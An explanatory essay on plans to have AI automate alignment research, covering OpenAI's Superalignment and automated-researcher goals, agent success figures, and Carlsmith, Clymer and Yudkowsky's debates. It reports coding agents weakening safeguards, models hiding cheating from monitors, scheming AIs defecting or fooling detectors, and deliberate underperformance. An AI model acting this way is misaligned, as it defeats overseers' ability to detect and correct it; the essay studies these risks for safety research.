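Suppose there is a 10% chance that today's AI would try to pursue a goal other than its task, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that it would succeed if it tried. The risk is then 1 in 10,000, which might be acceptable. If a superhuman AI is just as likely to try but would succeed 90% of the time, the risk is 9%. To show that the risk is still only 1 in 10,000, its makers would have to show that the chance of it trying is about 1 in 9,000, and they have no test that could do this.

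The chance that a model will try might also change. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its risk report that its models' abilities and tendencies might both change suddenly as the models grow. The makers in Goertzel's scenario would face this problem within a single project, because they could test the builder only before it made itself smarter.

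## Is asking AI to solve alignment the same plan?

Several AI companies hope to have AI do much of the research that would make later, more powerful AI safe. This resembles Goertzel's suggestion in that people give an AI a limited job and then rely on the result to govern systems far more capable than the people themselves. But Goertzel wanted to find out what humanity would want, while the companies need a reliable way to give an AI any goal at all, a problem that Yudkowsky left outside CEV in 2004.

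The companies would also start with less capable AIs than Goertzel's, which makes itself smarter than its makers before it does any useful work. They would begin with AIs about as good as human researchers, split the research into tasks that take a few hours or days, and have people look at the results. People can more easily confine an AI near their own level, and they can stop the work if something looks wrong. But the companies expect the AIs to improve and people to check less and less of their work, so the two plans could look much the same by the end.

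### From Superalignment to an automated researcher

OpenAI adopted this strategy in July 2023, when it announced a team called Superalignment, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the alignment researcher Jan Leike. The team planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, run it on a huge number of computers and use it to align superintelligence. OpenAI gave the team four years and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then.

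The team lasted ten months. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members into other groups. Leike wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He went to Anthropic to continue the same kind of work.

In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI set itself new deadlines of September 2026 for an "automated research intern" and March 2028 for an automated AI researcher. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had met the first deadline. By "intern" OpenAI means an AI that works under people's direction on clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would keep a skilled researcher busy for a few days.

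The new goal is broader than the old one. Sutskever and Leike wanted an AI that would do alignment research, whereas the automated researcher will also work on making AI more capable. OpenAI points out that the same system "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher", but this means that the AI people are counting on to make later systems safe will also speed up their development.

OpenAI admits that it doesn't yet know how to safely reach full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI with little human help. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published his own essay at about the same time. According to Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Pachocki described growing dangers and called for a voluntary slowdown by AI companies and mandatory safety rules.

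### What the agents can do so far

OpenAI followed this in November with *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, which estimates how often its agents complete research tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
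| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI cautions that some of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over, rather than from better agents. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, quotes OpenAI as saying that "humans are still central to AI development". OpenAI had reported in September that people stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful four- to eight-hour tasks.

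These figures cover all kinds of AI research, and the companies have published much less about alignment research. EconoTimes reports that contributions to safety and alignment at OpenAI rose 77% from January to September, the largest absolute increase of any research area. But OpenAI counts these contributions in workweeks, as a rough measure of where researchers put their effort, so the increase doesn't measure how good the agents are at alignment. OpenAI attributes the rise to new hires, staff who moved into safety work, and the aftermath of a security incident in July.

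Anthropic has a result that does measure performance. Observatory Agent Phenomenology's *AGI/ASI Frontiers* (2026), a news digest, reports that the company's "Automated Alignment Researchers" reached a PGR of 0.97 in April, with caveats about production-scale use. PGR stands for "performance gap recovered", a measure that the Superalignment team introduced in 2023. A weak model teaches a stronger one, much as people would have to teach an AI smarter than themselves, and researchers calculate:

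PGR = (strong model taught by the weak one − weak model) / (strong model taught with correct answers − weak model)

Suppose the weak model gets 60% of a set of questions right, and the strong model could reach 80% if it learned from correct answers. If the strong model reaches 79.4% by learning from the weak model's flawed answers, the PGR is 19.4 / 20 = 0.97. This is an impressive score, but calculating it requires the correct answers, which nobody would have for the questions that people most want a superhuman AI to answer.

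OpenAI said in an October 20 incident report, which EconoTimes mentions, that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior.

### What experiments can check

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), argues that the plan has a real chance of working. His target is an AI that safely does alignment research at least as well as the top human experts, which Leike calls an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product). Carlsmith thinks this is the right target because if people could build an aligned superintelligence by themselves, they could also build the MVP, and then build the superintelligence much faster with its help. They could still evaluate the research as it appeared and intervene only when they saw a problem.

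This works only if they can recognize a problem when they see one, so Carlsmith sorts research by how people judge it:

| Kind of research | How people judge it | An example from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | A measured score improves | Getting a model to cheat on fewer tests |
| Normal science | By experiments, predictions and proofs | Finding out which parts of a network produce a false explanation |
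| Conceptual research | By thinking and arguing about it | Deciding what evidence would show that an AI is safe |

Carlsmith classes research by how people can check it, not by how much original thought it takes. Einstein's theory of relativity was an enormous conceptual advance, but Carlsmith wouldn't call it conceptual research, because physicists could test it by experiment and check the mathematics. His standard example of conceptual research is philosophy, where people still disagree about most of the big questions. He is fairly optimistic about automating the other two kinds, because people have a good record of judging them and AI companies need to solve similar problems to automate biology or their own engineering.

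A small calculation shows how much depends on checking. Suppose that a project consists of 20 tasks and that an agent gets each one right 46% of the time, like OpenAI's agents on tasks of two to four hours. It retries each task until a checker accepts the result. If attempts are independent and the checker never rejects a right answer, then:

| Wrong answers that the checker catches | Chance that all 20 accepted answers are right |
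|---|---|
| All of them | 100% |
| 9 in 10 | 11% |
| Half | 1 in 10,000 |
| None | 1 in 5.6 million |

An agent that fails more than half the time still finishes the project after about 43 attempts if its checker is perfect. If the checker catches only half the mistakes, the finished project will almost certainly contain one.

Carlsmith proposes automating the experimental research first and using it to improve people's ability to check the rest. Researchers could have one AI argue for the true answer to a question and another for a false one, and see which forms of debate lead an ignorant judge to the truth. They could hide recent results in string theory from an AI and test whether physicists from other fields can use the AI to reproduce them. To come closer to conceptual research, they could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test which methods help readers find them.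 They could also study how models generalize. If a model trained on easy problems behaves well on medium ones, that is some evidence about how it will behave on hard ones that nobody can grade.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues are less hopeful in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute. They criticize a plan in which AI agents assemble a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, for each new generation of agents. The agents take over the main responsibility for research once they outperform people at every relevant task. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the AIs aren't scheming, which means covertly pursuing a hidden goal, and argue that the plan could still produce "compelling but catastrophically misleading" assessments of whether an AI is safe. Alignment research contains many "fuzzy" tasks, which people find hard to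 supervise.

Carlsmith agrees that a safety case is partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine a lot of different evidence into one judgment. That judgment can be wrong even when every experiment was done correctly. If ten independent tests each have a 20% chance of missing a dangerous flaw, the chance that they all miss it is about 1 in 10 million. If all ten rely on the same mistaken idea of what to look for, the chance may still be 20%.

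A commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research* suspected that alignment research may be harder to automate than research that makes AI more capable, however much work people put in. A company can judge an AI's capabilities by revenue, but it must rely on fallible human judgment to decide whether the AI is aligned. It can also recover from a failed attempt to make an AI more capable. Carlsmith accepts the point about recovery, because a bug that ruins a training run costs money, while a mistake in a safety case might leave nobody to try again.

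### When to stop checking

At some point the AIs would do more research than people can follow. In *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* (2025), AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer asked how a company could know that this was safe. By his definition, a company has passed the buck once AI agents do most of its AI research and human oversight makes little difference to safety. This could happen while people still officially approve everything. If agents complete 10,000 four-hour tasks a day, a reviewer would need 167 hours to spend one minute on each of that day's tasks. OpenAI hasn't passed the buck yet. In mid-August, its research organization used about three workdays of agent effort for each workday of human labor.

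Clymer sets two conditions for handing the work over to AIs. The AIs must be more capable than the people they replace at everything relevant to the job. To test this, the company could work with them for several months, or remove a year's safety research from their training data and see whether they rediscover it. They must also be at least as trustworthy as those people, and remain so until they finish. He expects the second condition to be harder to verify, and offers several arguments that a company could combine to support the claim that it is met.

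The most direct support for handing alignment research over to AIs is evidence that they aren't faking good behavior, along with reasons to think they would notice and correct any drift in each other. A company could also arrange the AIs so that no group can misbehave without setting off an alarm, which might work for a while even if none of them were aligned. The company could have AIs research whether to hand over while people still supervised them, and examine samples of their records to see whether further human research would add much. Finally, it could reward the AIs for behaving well, for example by paying them to report each other.

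Clymer compares the AIs with human staff because human staff aren't perfectly trustworthy either. This is a reasonable standard for the quality of research but a weaker one for safety, because one dishonest employee can't do as much damage as thousands of copies of an AI with the same fault. Clymer agrees that the checks on AIs should be much stricter than those on people. He would need to be confident, for instance, that the AIs he put in charge of safety wouldn't weaken their own safeguards, as OpenAI's two agents did.

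He describes a "one-time hand off", in which one AI does all the remaining work, and an "iterated" one, in which each AI only has to build a somewhat more capable successor that people would have reason to trust. Goertzel's proposal is the first kind. It also includes no test of either condition after the AI has improved itself, when the results would matter.

Even an alignment MVP would need time to do its work. Carlsmith thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rush through alignment research while AI was rapidly improving itself, so he wants companies to be able to slow down. But OpenAI reported that when it restricted work on its Astra models in August, the computing power going to them fell by a further 59% within a week. Researchers moved most of that computing power to other models, where the increase offset about 85% of the fall.

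### Judges who reward the wrong answer

In the discussion under *How might we safely pass the buck to AI*, Yudkowsky asked what simple principle would let people train an AI to give them good arguments about alignment if they can't tell good arguments from bad ones. He thought that without a clear answer, a long, complicated proposal might be like a perpetual motion machine with so many parts that its inventor has lost track of the laws of physics.

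His example is the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. Suppose that in 2020 it believes human-level AI will arrive around 2050, mostly because everyone around it believes the same. It runs essay contests to find out what it is getting wrong, but its judges always give the prize to somebody who says the risk is even smaller than they thought. An AI trained on the judges' decisions will learn to write reassuring essays. To get an AI that says "you have no idea when this will happen", the foundation would need judges who could already recognize that as a better answer.

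Clymer agreed that training an AI to say what its makers want to hear wouldn't work. He suggested instead training it to imitate a good researcher, such as Yudkowsky. The first AI would imitate Yudkowsky working for three months. Copies of it would help build an AI that imitated six months of his work, which would help build one for twelve months, and so on. Twelve doublings would turn three months into about a thousand years. Each AI would differ only slightly from the last, so Clymer hoped that each could tell whether its successor was sound.

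Yudkowsky compared this to a government in which people with an IQ of 60 control people with an IQ of 80, who control people with an IQ of 100, and so on up to 140. Clymer replied that the people at the bottom wouldn't control those at the top. Instead, each AI would supervise the next one closely at first and then trust it to build another.

Wentworth objected to dividing the work because some problems have to be solved one step after another. Ten people with three months each can't always do what one person does in six months. If they work in sequence, each has to pass on everything they have understood in a short summary. Splitting the work into trivially small pieces would avoid some of these problems, but the combined result isn't necessarily safe even if each piece is. Wentworth added that the research organization Ought had tried roughly this experiment years before, and it "did not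 work at all".

Clymer said the chain was only an illustration and that he didn't expect it to be efficient. He instead expected companies to train AIs mostly on problems with answers they could check, then adjust them for harder ones. Wentworth asked why anyone should trust an AI trained on checkable problems to judge whether its successor was safe, which isn't a checkable problem. Clymer answered that people can watch how an AI changes its mind when it gets new evidence, without having to recognize the right conclusion themselves. If it does this as sensibly as the most reasonable people, he said, they can let it think for a long time and expect it to end up roughly where such people would.

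This is the best reply to the essay contest, because people can often recognize good reasoning about questions they can't answer. Open Philanthropy's judges could have tested an AI on forecasts whose outcomes were already known. But the reply still assumes that an AI that reasons well in front of its makers isn't just acting and will reason the same way later.

### Is an AI that can do the work already too dangerous?

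Yudkowsky, who pictured the AI as an actress, doubted that anyone could train it to imitate him successfully "without her going dangerous". He thought that a mind capable of this would have begun to reflect on itself and make itself more coherent. Soares and Yudkowsky argue in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that an AI able to solve the alignment problem would already be too dangerous to trust with it.

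Carlsmith calls a general version of this view "if science then scheming". He notes that it implies strong predictions about how much science people will be able to do with AIs that don't scheme. An AI that schemes has to understand its situation and care about the distant future, and a research assistant may need to do neither. The assistant could work towards short-term targets, as under MONA, even if the research as a whole serves a long-term purpose. It also only has to match the best human researchers, and being that capable hasn't led any of them to take over the world. Carlsmith also expects any AI that could escape human control to be capable of alignment research, so somebody should have AIs that are good enough at that research before humans lose control.

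Claude did serious science in helping to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, and nobody reported any sign of scheming. That is some evidence against the strongest form of the objection. But a mathematician guided the work, and a computer could check every line. Yudkowsky worries about an AI that thinks for itself about alignment for a very long time, which nobody has tried.

Clymer thought the main problem for human researchers was preventing the first AI in his chain from being dangerous, and he hoped to solve it by experiment. For example, a monitor might catch an AI thinking, "I will do these six-month tasks safely, but then defect when I have to create the next successor". Another commenter asked what the company would do then, since training the AI not to think such things would probably just make it better at hiding them. Carlsmith cites evidence for this from Baker and colleagues,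 who found in 2025 that training a model not to write down bad intentions hid its cheating but didn't remove it.

Clymer suggested that the company train the AI against one detector and keep a second in reserve to check whether the scheming has really gone. The commenter replied that the company mostly wouldn't know whether it had made progress or had fooled both detectors. Clymer accepted that this would take a lot of care and suspicion. His method is a good test if the detectors work in very different ways, such as when one reads the AI's written reasoning and the other examines its network. It gets weaker each time the company uses the second detector to decide which version of the AI to keep.

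Carlsmith would consider using an AI that might be scheming, but only as a last resort, only for research that people could check thoroughly, and only while they kept it from escaping or manipulating anyone. He finds this option frightening. The AI could also do poor work on purpose, so the company would need to be able to detect that.

### Where an extrapolator falls

Building a volition extrapolator is mostly conceptual work by Carlsmith's distinction, but some parts are normal science. Researchers can test whether a model of Fred's brain predicts what he will say tomorrow, so an AI that improved such models would get clear feedback. They could also adapt one of Carlsmith's ideas by simulating a thousand years of a simple civilization and checking whether the extrapolator had predicted what its inhabitants came to want.

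But that would test only the forecast. What counts as growing wiser and how to combine people's wishes are philosophical questions that experiments can't settle. Carlsmith considered AIs in 2025 better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates, so an AI might well give excellent answers. But people would have to judge those answers by thinking and arguing, which hasn't led them to agree on such questions so far.

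Alignment research has an advantage because its mistakes can show up in an AI's behavior, while a misunderstanding built into an extrapolator might never show. For example, if researchers train an AI on a bad definition of honesty, it may well tell a lie that somebody catches.

Clymer's chain of imitations is itself a small extrapolator. It estimates what Yudkowsky would conclude about alignment if he thought for a thousand years, and its builders have to decide whom the imitated Yudkowsky talks to and what he reads in that time. But it covers only one person and one subject, and the builders could compare the first step with three months of the real Yudkowsky's work. They could also give the final answer to human researchers, who could test at least some of its suggestions on weaker AIs.

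If Carlsmith is right about the order, people should use automated experiments to learn how to judge conceptual work before they rely on AI for much of it. An extrapolator would then come near the end of the research, after AIs had earned some trust on questions whose answers people can check, whereas Goertzel would have the AI build it first.
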